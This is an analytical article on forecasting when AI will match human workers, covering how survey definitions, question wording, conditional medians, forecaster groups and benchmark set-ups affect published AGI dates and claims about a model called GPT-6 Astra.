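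The passing score has to allow for luck. Suppose the experts accept 70% of the trainees' work, and an AI system is exactly as good. The system would fail about half the time if it had to match or beat the trainees' score, but only about 13% of the time if it could finish up to five points behind. There should also be a minimum score for each profession, but it can't be very strict with only 40 assignments in each of five professions. An equally good system would, by chance, finish more than ten points behind in at least one profession about 52% of the time, and more than 20 points behind about 9% of the time.

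The draft might read:

"On what date before 1 January 2036 will an AI system first match graduate trainees in University X's annual work trial?

"Each November from 2027 to 2035, the university will set 200 unpublished assignments, 40 each in accountancy, law, civil engineering, market research and public policy. A trainee with a relevant degree and one to three years' experience will complete each one without AI. Trainees and AI systems will receive the same files and may question the same person, who plays the client.

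"Three practitioners, who will not be told who did the work, will vote on whether they would send it to a client after at most 30 minutes of corrections. A system matches the trainees if its acceptance rate is no more than 5 percentage points below theirs overall and no more than 20 points below in any profession. Its total running cost, including failed attempts, must not exceed the trainees' pay.

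Developers must enter their system before the university releases the assignments, and the system may submit one answer to each. It may use tools, write programs and run copies of itself, but nobody may help or alter it during the trial.

"The resolution date is the last day of the trial, however long the marking takes. Developers' own claims do not count. Three judges, named before forecasting opens and barred from forecasting, will settle disputes by majority vote. If no system has matched the trainees by the deadline, the question resolves as 'not before 2036' if the university has held at least five trials. Otherwise, Metaculus will annul it."

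## Comparing forecast dates made under different definitions

Forecasts of when AI will match people at work range from 2027 to 2116. Two published dates can differ because of how the event was defined, how the question was worded, who answered and when they answered. The definition gets most of the attention, although it sometimes explains very little of the difference.

The forecasts in the table come from four sources. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest long-range forecasts from its expert panel, LEAP. Superforecasters are people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Metaculus publishes its members' forecasts, and the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario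 AI 2027, publishes its own researchers' forecasts.

| Event | Forecasters | Date of forecast | Median date (quartiles in brackets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence: machines do every task better and more cheaply | 1,714 AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour: the same for every occupation | 774 AI researchers | October 2023 | 2116 |
| AGI in all non-physical occupations, as judged by most of the panel | LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 2050 (2039 to 2065), if it happens before 2100 |
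| The same | LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 2030 |
| Weakly general AI | About 1,800 Metaculus members | 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029) |
| General AI | About 1,900 Metaculus members | 26 October 2026 | 8 November 2030 (26 March 2028 to October 2036) |
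| Automated Coder | Three AI Futures Project researchers | August 2026 | November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Probably during 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI Futures Project | November 2026 | No median given; 35–65% chance before 2028 |

### Two dates from one survey

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. They asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others about the full automation of labour, which is reached when, for any job, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply". They told both groups to ignore advantages that come from being human, as in jury service,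 and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. A similar survey of 738 researchers in 2022 gave 2060 and 2164, and one in 2016 gave 2061 and 2136. The two dates were more than 60 years apart in all three surveys.

The definitions can't explain this. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the tasks that make up any occupation, so full automation should be feasible no later than HLMI. For example, a surgeon operates, talks to patients and deals with emergencies, and machines could do all of these. Combining them is also one of the surgeon's tasks, so machines could do that too, even if it is harder than doing each one separately.

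The choice of respondents can't explain the gap either, because Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random. They say they don't know the reason, but they note two differences in how they asked. They told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They also had the other group, before giving a date for full automation, estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

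The assumption about disruption probably doesn't explain the 69-year gap. Adamczewski (2024) recalculated the combined HLMI forecast in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that it reaches 80% in 2110. For disruption alone to lower that probability to about 50%, researchers would have to expect a 38% chance of a disruption severe enough to prevent automation until after 2110. The list of occupations seems a more likely cause, because someone who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs.

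The full-automation date is also unusually sensitive to small changes of opinion. Adamczewski found that researchers' probabilities of full automation by 2080 and by 2100 formed two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The average probability rises slowly, from 20% in 2051 to 50% in about 2110, or half a percentage point a year. If everyone raised their probability by five points, the 50% date would come at least ten years earlier. The HLMI forecast rises from 20% to 50% in 16 years, so the same change would move its 50% date by less than three years. This may be why the full-automation date moved by 48 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while the HLMI date moved by 13.

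The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues gives a different explanation, which is that full automation requires deployment as well as capability. But the survey explicitly asked about feasibility, so the need for deployment is not a good reason for a later date here.

### Asking for a year or a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the question. They asked half of the researchers how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They gave the other half fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years, and asked for the probability that HLMI would arrive within each. For the same event, the first group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, and the second group's after 34 years, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

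*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect in a 2019 survey, where asking for years made the predicted time to human-level AI 57% shorter. One possible reason is that respondents who must name a year for a 90% chance can't easily say that the event may never happen. Nobody has shown which form of the question produces better forecasts, so it would be wrong to treat either date as the surveyed researchers' real opinion.

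The forecast date also depends on how the answers are combined. Researchers gave a mean of about 784,000 years for a 50% chance of full automation, because a few people entered enormous numbers, but the median was 70 years. Grace and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the probabilities for each calendar year.

Adamczewski prefers to take the median of those probabilities and to pool the answers about tasks and occupations, arguing that they concern the same event. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Part of the reason for pooling is that people quote the survey selectively. Adamczewski found seven articles that reported either date, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. A pooled figure is harder to cherry-pick, but neither group gave 2073 as its date, so the pooled figure is less useful for studying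 how wording affects forecasts.

### When a date assumes that the event happens

The LEAP survey of April and May 2026 used a more detailed definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available and, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It may cost up to five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

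The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that most panel members would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. It then asked what year this would happen, assuming it did. The question avoids the confusion about vote shares in the panel's 2025 survey, but people are still forecasting the panel's opinion.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and a date of 2050. That date is a conditional median, which assumes that agreement happens before 2100. It is earlier than an ordinary median because it excludes the 20% chance that agreement doesn't happen by then. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% gives the overall probability.

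| By the year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Since 62.5% is halfway between 50% and 75%, the unconditional median is about halfway between 2050 and 2065, or roughly 2057. A headline such as "Experts expect AGI by 2050" is therefore about seven years too early, if "expect" means "think more likely than not".

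The 2057 figure is approximate for two reasons. First, it assumes that the probability rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065. Forecasts usually rise more slowly in later years, which would make the true date slightly earlier. Second, 80% and 2050 are medians of separate sets of answers. Suppose three experts give chances of 60%, 80% and 95%, with conditional dates of 2050, 2070 and 2040 respectively. The medians are 80% and 2050, but none of the three gave that pair of answers. An exact result would require calculating each person's unconditional date before taking the median.

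The correction grows quickly as the chance of the event falls. If the experts had given a 60% chance before 2100, the conditional probability would need to reach 83% instead of 62.5%. If they had given less than 50%, there would be no unconditional median date before 2100, even though the conditional median could still be 2050.

Other forecasts depend on less obvious conditions. Zhang and colleagues note that the type of curve they fitted to people's answers eventually reaches 100%, which leaves no room for "never". Grace and colleagues used the same type, so their dates of 2047 and 2116 also assume that the event will eventually happen. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that companies and governments don't deliberately slow AI down. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance before 2028 on that assumption, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past 2027, the overall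 chance is 35%.

A footnote in the institute's own article describes AGI as outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile in LEAP's definition, so quoting the footnote with the 2050 date attaches the forecast to the wrong event.

### Twenty years between two milestones

The same LEAP experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, on METR's measure of time horizons. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. The experts therefore expected AGI 20 years after AI reaches this software milestone, or about 27 years after using the unconditional date.

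Longer tasks alone can't account for this gap. If time horizons kept doubling every seven months, they would double 34 times in 20 years, and AI could do software tasks that take a person more than ten million years. The experts must expect progress to slow dramatically, or think that AGI depends on abilities that software tasks don't test. The definition supports the second explanation because it requires success in every non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that AI couldn't yet do would delay the date.

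The forecast for software already looks too late. When the survey began, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. By autumn, GPT-6 Astra had a 50% horizon of about a working week. If its 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, as METR found for earlier models, it is about 7 to 10 hours. The event that experts forecast for 2030 may therefore have happened in 2026, although the ratio varies between models and could be larger for Astra.

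The software result doesn't imply that AGI will also come four years early. An expert who thought that the other professions were the main obstacle could accept the result and keep the 2050 date. But one could reasonably ask which professions they had in mind, and why.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2030

Metaculus members expect general AI much earlier than the LEAP experts do. Their forecast reaches 75% in October 2036, while the LEAP experts' overall chance of AGI by 2039 is only 20%. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, since Metaculus requires success on four tests and LEAP requires it across all non-physical work. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting sites tend to produce earlier dates because they have to choose specific, checkable conditions, which are easier to meet than a broad idea of AGI. Metaculus's definition is harder to meet in one respect, because it includes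 a physical task, assembling a model car, and LEAP's excludes physical work.

In another Metaculus forecast, members expected the first superintelligent AI to appear 28.1 months after the first weakly general one. Counting from September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Adding medians is only a rough guide, and just 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, but it is still odd to expect superintelligence before general AI. Perhaps members think a superintelligent system might not have assembled a model car, as the general AI question requires, or perhaps the people who answered the superintelligence question expect faster progress.

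The AI Futures Project forecasts a series of milestones, which it defines mainly by what an AI company would choose to do. An Automated Coder exists when the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

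*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gave separate dates for the Automated Coder. One of its simpler methods extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI doubled the speed of coding, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall median, which also drew on a fuller model and other evidence, was November 2027.

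The exact requirement has little effect on the forecast date here. Raising it from 20-fold to 32-fold would add less than four months, whereas using a doubling time of seven months instead of five would add more than eight.

By 10 November the group had changed its forecasts to much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's model had implied less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

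This was a good reason to revise the forecasts, but the size of the revision depends heavily on one rough estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At the lower end, AI's contribution would be far smaller, and the group would presumably have moved its dates less.

The AI Futures Project's date for TED-AI is decades earlier than LEAP's date for AGI, even though matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, as TED-AI must, is at least as demanding as beating the 90th percentile on 90% of tasks, as LEAP's AGI must. LEAP adds a cost limit, commercial availability and a panel vote, which might account for a few years of the gap. Most of the rest must come from the forecasters and the evidence they had, not from the definition.

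### The same people, different events

Asking the same people about several events helps to measure the effect of a definition. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) did this with a survey that 164 people completed at three AI conferences in summer 2018. Respondents forecast when AI systems would collectively be able to do a given share of the tasks people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical person.

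| Share of paid tasks | Median time to a 50% chance | Approximate year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years | 2028 |
| 90% | 25 years | 2043 |
| 99% | 50 years | 2068 |

Raising the share from 50% to 90% added 15 years to the forecast, and raising it to 99% added another 25. Requiring one broadly capable system, instead of a collection of specialised ones, raised the 90% forecast from 25 to 32.5 years. It didn't change the median answer for 99%, perhaps because people thought only a general system could do nearly everything.

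These gaps are probably somewhat too large, because the survey always presented the shares in ascending order. A respondent who had just answered "25 years" for 90% may have felt obliged to give a much later date for 99%. But even if the order doubled the gaps, going from 50% to 99% would still add 20 years.

A much easier definition had no visible effect on the forecast date in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, which used new respondents. In 2019 they asked 296 researchers when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Grace and colleagues had used an "every task" standard in 2016. The 2019 median was 2060, and the 2016 median was 2058 when calculated in the same way.

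Zhang and colleagues also repeated the original question to people who had taken part in 2016. The 49 people whose answers they could match gave a median of 2076, so in 2019 the stricter definition produced a date 16 years later than the looser one. That is roughly what one would expect, but the 49 had also given slightly later dates than average in 2016, and such a small group could differ from the others by chance.

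The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced a larger contrast. According to Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making and discussing forecasts. One question, on "advanced AI", used four tests very similar to those on Metaculus, but without the model car. The superforecasters' median forecast was 2060.

In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance that AGI would exist by 2070, and the experts gave 25%. AGI meant that cheap AI could fully substitute for human labour, or that AI had transformed the world just as profoundly. For transformative AI by the same date, superforecasters gave 3.8% and the experts gave 16%. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grew to more than 115% of its previous peak.

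So the superforecasters thought AI would more likely than not pass the four tests by 2060, but very probably wouldn't replace human labour or cause explosive growth in the following decade. The comparison is imperfect because 78 superforecasters answered the later survey, while only about 33 had answered the question about advanced AI. The later survey also offered no reward for accuracy. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap between a probability above 50% and one below 4%.

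Forecasts made under growth-based definitions often have no median date. In the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of a year with more than 15% growth by 2100 at 2.75%, so their forecast can't be converted into a median date this century. Economists were similarly cautious when Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked them to imagine that by 2030 AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks. They forecast US growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050.

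Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do, not about how soon it would arrive. For growth-based definitions, a better estimate of capability from an AI researcher would therefore resolve only the smaller part of the disagreement.

### Who answered, and when

Different groups can give very different dates for the same event. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh in which two groups of AI and robotics experts gave medians of 2065 and 2061 for high-level machine intelligence, while readers of an online article about a poker-playing AI gave 2039. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' own survey, people at a conference on human-level AI expected every milestone sooner than people at two general AI conferences, unsurprisingly, since researchers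 who think human-level AI is centuries away have less reason to attend a conference about it.

Non-experts sometimes give later dates than experts. In the LEAP survey, the public expected AI to reliably complete eight-hour software tasks seven years later than the experts did. Superforecasters have given both later and earlier dates than experts. Their median date for advanced AI in the 2022 tournament was 14 years later than the experts' 2046, but in 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than its experts for both AGI and software tasks.

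One way to choose between groups of forecasters is to compare their recent accuracy. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that developments the leaders predicted within six months would take 6 to 18 months would have done well.

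This is a good reason to give company leaders' short-term predictions more weight than sceptics usually do. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because people who habitually predict fast progress tend to be right during a period of fast progress, whether or not they understand its causes. Company leaders also benefit when investors believe powerful AI is close.

When a survey was taken matters because forecasters have changed their minds quickly. The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus's date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and by October it was 2030.

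Individual forecasters have changed their dates just as fast. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Eli Lifland's median for the Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 in the first months of the year. In August the median was January 2030, and by November Lifland expected the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. A six-month-old forecast from this group may be badly out of date, even though the definitions have not changed.

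Forecast dates don't always get closer. Zhang and colleagues asked the same 49 people twice, just over three years apart, and the group's forecast for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, although the change was not statistically significant. Sarma and colleagues mention an older finding, from a limited set of predictions, that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked. The forecast for HLMI was 24 years ahead in the 2023 survey, and LEAP's conditional median for AGI was 24 years ahead in 2026, both within that range. But the HLMI forecast was about 37 years ahead in 2022, so the pattern is far from reliable.

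### Disagreement under one definition

Sarma and colleagues conclude that substantial disagreement remains even when people share a definition and the same information. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts are an example. The three researchers work together, use the same model and agree on what an Automated Coder is, but their median dates for its arrival ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. They differed far more about how late it might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance by April 2030, and Lifland by October 2070.

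The same happens in large groups. In a 2025 LEAP survey, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. The list of problems is short and public, so the experts can't have had very different events in mind. They mostly disagreed about AI. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 suggests the less confident group were much too pessimistic.

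Sarma and colleagues note that superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI even after months of structured debate. Better definitions can show forecasters what they disagree about, but some will still disagree.

### How to compare two published dates

The survey by Grace and colleagues gives 2047 for HLMI, and the LEAP survey gives 2050 for AGI. The following steps show why these similar dates don't establish that experts barely changed their minds between October 2023 and spring 2026.

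1. Find the original questions and decide which event is harder. Summaries are often wrong. Sarma and colleagues, for instance, pair the 2047 date with a definition from an older survey, about doing "most human professions" as well as a typical person. In fact HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, and machines must be cheaper than people. LEAP's AGI covers only non-physical work, allows failure on 10% of tasks and can cost five times as much as a person. HLMI is clearly harder, so it should come later.

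2. Put both dates on the same footing. LEAP's date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the unconditional median is about 2057. The HLMI date assumes no major disruption to science and leaves no room for "never", and the survey didn't collect the probabilities needed to remove those assumptions. The fairest comparison is therefore between the two conditional dates, with a note that the conditions differ.

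3. Compare answers to the same form of question. LEAP asked for a year. The researchers who had to give years for HLMI, instead of probabilities, produced a median of about 2040, not 2047.

4. Compare probabilities as well as medians. By about 2040, those researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance, while the LEAP experts gave AGI a little over 25%, even assuming that it would arrive before 2100. This comparison still works when one of the forecasts never reaches 50%.

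5. Check who answered and when. Grace and colleagues surveyed authors of AI papers. LEAP's experts also include economists, policy researchers and industry leaders, and they answered two and a half years later, after a period of very fast progress.

After these steps, the dates no longer agree. The more recent forecast, which is for the easier event, gives a date about ten years later than the other. We would expect an easier event and a more recent forecast to each make the date earlier. The most likely explanations are that LEAP's wider range of experts is more cautious than AI researchers are, and that its members expect a majority of the panel to be slow to agree that AGI exists. Asking one group both questions on the same day, in random order, would show how much of the gap comes from the questions and how much from the people.

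## Judging whether a marker has been met

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to this model, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, pointed out that neither of them named a definition, a test or a threshold.

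These claims lack a marker, so anyone judging them has to define one first, then check whether the evidence comes from the right system and set-up and whether the comparison with people is fair.

### Which tests Astra had taken

The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes one of them, the coffee test, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Another is Nilsson's employment test, for which Columbia Engineering's *What's AGI and why are AI experts skeptical* gives accountant, construction worker and marriage counsellor as example jobs.

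| Proposed test | What the system has to do | Evidence for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | Direct |
| METR's time horizon | Complete long software tasks | Direct |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do ordinary jobs acceptably | Direct for some office tasks, none for physical work |
| Turing's imitation game | Pass for a person in conversation | From earlier GPT models |
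| Lovelace test | Create something that its designers cannot account for | From earlier GPT models |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | None at launch |

The AGI Society attributes the evidence for the imitation game and the Lovelace test to earlier models. The other entries follow from Astra's published results. At launch, these covered reasoning, computer use, browsing, programming, cybersecurity, science and professional work, none of which requires a body, so a judge would have had no evidence for the coffee test.

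OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and the company built GDPval to measure such work, but it gave no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). The omission doesn't show that Astra did badly, and OpenAI did report scores on two other tests of professional work, Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench. Because a company chooses which results to announce, a judge should decide which tests matter before reading the announcement.

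### One system's results

OpenAI published a Navier–Stokes proof within days of Astra's launch, but a more capable internal model found it, so the proof shouldn't count as evidence for Astra. The Turing test evidence also comes from a different model, GPT-4.5, which passed for human in the 2025 experiment. Astra might do worse if its developers had trained it to be open about being an AI.

Sceptics can make the same mistake. The economist Basil Halperin told Fortune that AI had "absolutely" not reached AGI, and described asking a model to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the model was GPT-5.6, not its successor, Astra. Brockman had singled out Astra's ability to operate a computer as particularly important, so Halperin's experience is weak evidence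 about Astra, though it is a fair complaint about GPT-5.6.

### Two official scores on one benchmark

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises the higher of the model's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, 99.9% rather than 62.7%. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published both scores and explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the main difference between them is what the model could remember.

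In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes as it plays. The other set-up, called the provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The table shows Astra's scores at several settings for reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
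|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. They differ by 37 points, but at the same "high" setting the adapter raised the score by 45 points. The effort setting hardly mattered once the model could keep its reasoning. The 99.9% run, which used the adapter, cost about $19,000, while the 62.7% run cost $26,000.

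The adapter works by preserving the model's memory, so heavy prompt optimisation doesn't describe this gap well. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings from independent researchers that Astra's record scores depend on such optimisation, which may be true of other benchmarks.

A judge could reasonably use either score, as long as the question writer chose it in advance. The adapter seems closer to how people play, since people remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and an employer would use it too. The standard set-up is better for comparing models from different companies because they all get the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter was new in September, so a question written in the spring about the first model to score 90% would probably not have mentioned it, and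 forecasters would have had two official scores on opposite sides of the threshold.

ARC Prize also tested Astra with software that let it write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, the model built separate programs for navigating, fighting and predicting patrols. The human players had no such help, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

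### Whether the threshold moved

Huang had declared AGI before, on Lex Fridman's podcast in March. According to R&D World, the standard that time was an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars and then "kind of dies away". Huang added that 100,000 such agents had no chance of building Nvidia. The September post didn't mention the billion-dollar test. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this was hypothetical until someone did it.

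Fortune counted Huang's September declaration that AGI had arrived as his third. AGI can arrive only once, so either the earlier declarations were wrong or the definition had changed. Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, and Nvidia clearly benefits from enthusiasm about AI. *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Huang promised the 400,000 GPUs in the same announcement. A financial interest doesn't make a claim false, but it is a good reason to want a threshold that the claimant can't adjust.

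The consultancy Forrester defined its threshold in advance. It forecast that "competent AGI" would arrive between 2026 and 2030, and Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says this is now happening. But competent AGI only has to work within a specific domain under close supervision. A system could do that without being general, so setting the threshold early didn't make it a good marker for AGI.

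ARC Prize handled the problem best. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it said the same after Astra got one. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently, whereas the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize now plans harder benchmarks. It stated the limits of the test before any model did well, so it would be unfair to accuse it of moving the goalposts.

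Thresholds have moved in both directions. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser (2026) observes that researchers used to redraw the line between people and machines whenever a machine crossed it, while AI companies now try to erase the line.

### Whether anyone measured the people

To set a human baseline for ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for puzzle skill. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

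Leaving out the people who failed makes the baseline stricter, because those who finished were probably better players. But the players were members of the public, so the result can't show that Astra learns as fast as a trained graduate. It does refute ARC Prize's prediction that AI would still need many more actions than people even after it could solve the games.

Other comparisons from September had no baseline. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that there must be trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but he names no task or deadline, so his claim is as hard to test as Huang's. Roytburg presents the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks as things a well-educated adult can do, but they include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adults can do. A judge who adopted this description would hold the AI to a much higher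 standard than the definition sets.

### What the critics disagreed about

On the day of the launch, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* and was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach Marcus had recommended for years. Marcus mainly doubted its robustness, and expected Astra to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Marcus also complained that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had received early access. When Huang made the stronger claim, Marcus pointed to the ten tasks, which readers could at least check.

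The three AI researchers Musser interviewed disagree more about what AGI means than about what Astra can do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models because they could attempt almost anything, even though they did most things poorly. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is superhuman at one thing. On this view, generality is separate from level of performance, and Astra is only a better version of something that already existed. This use of "general" is coherent, but it makes AGI almost useless as a marker for graduate-level work, since a barely articulate model would qualify.

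Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, objects that current models are trained on the whole internet and use enormous computing power. Bach says a truly intelligent system would be more compact than people, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. That may be a good goal for research, but no human meets it, so a machine that learned exactly as well as a person would fail.

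Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish AGI as a research field, has used Astra and finds that it does only things he could do himself, but faster. He thinks it still lacks a creative spark. He means this as a criticism, but a system that could do everything an experienced researcher can do except the most creative part would already exceed most standards for a new graduate. His remark is one user's impression, based only on the tasks he tried.

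None of these disagreements would affect a question with written conditions. Metaculus's two questions on general AI, for example, stayed open because nobody had shown that Astra met all of their conditions.

### How forecasts of test scores turned out

Checking old forecasts shows which kinds of marker people tend to misjudge. In August 2025, Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

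| Marker | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Spring 2026 |
| A major unsolved mathematical problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |
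| Work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Output and employment | No large effect by late 2026 (most forecasters) | No large effect |

The mathematical forecast was the least accurate. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date about 30 years away, and the event happened in less than two years. Todd did little better, giving it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. One reason was the expectation that original insights would be much harder for models than difficult problems with known answers.

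Todd also blames straight-line extrapolation. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score rises from 4% to 7.7% in four months because the odds of a correct answer have doubled. A straight-line forecast would give 26% two years after the start, but if the odds keep doubling every four months, the score will be 73%. A forecaster can therefore predict the first few months correctly and still be years off on when the score reaches 50%.

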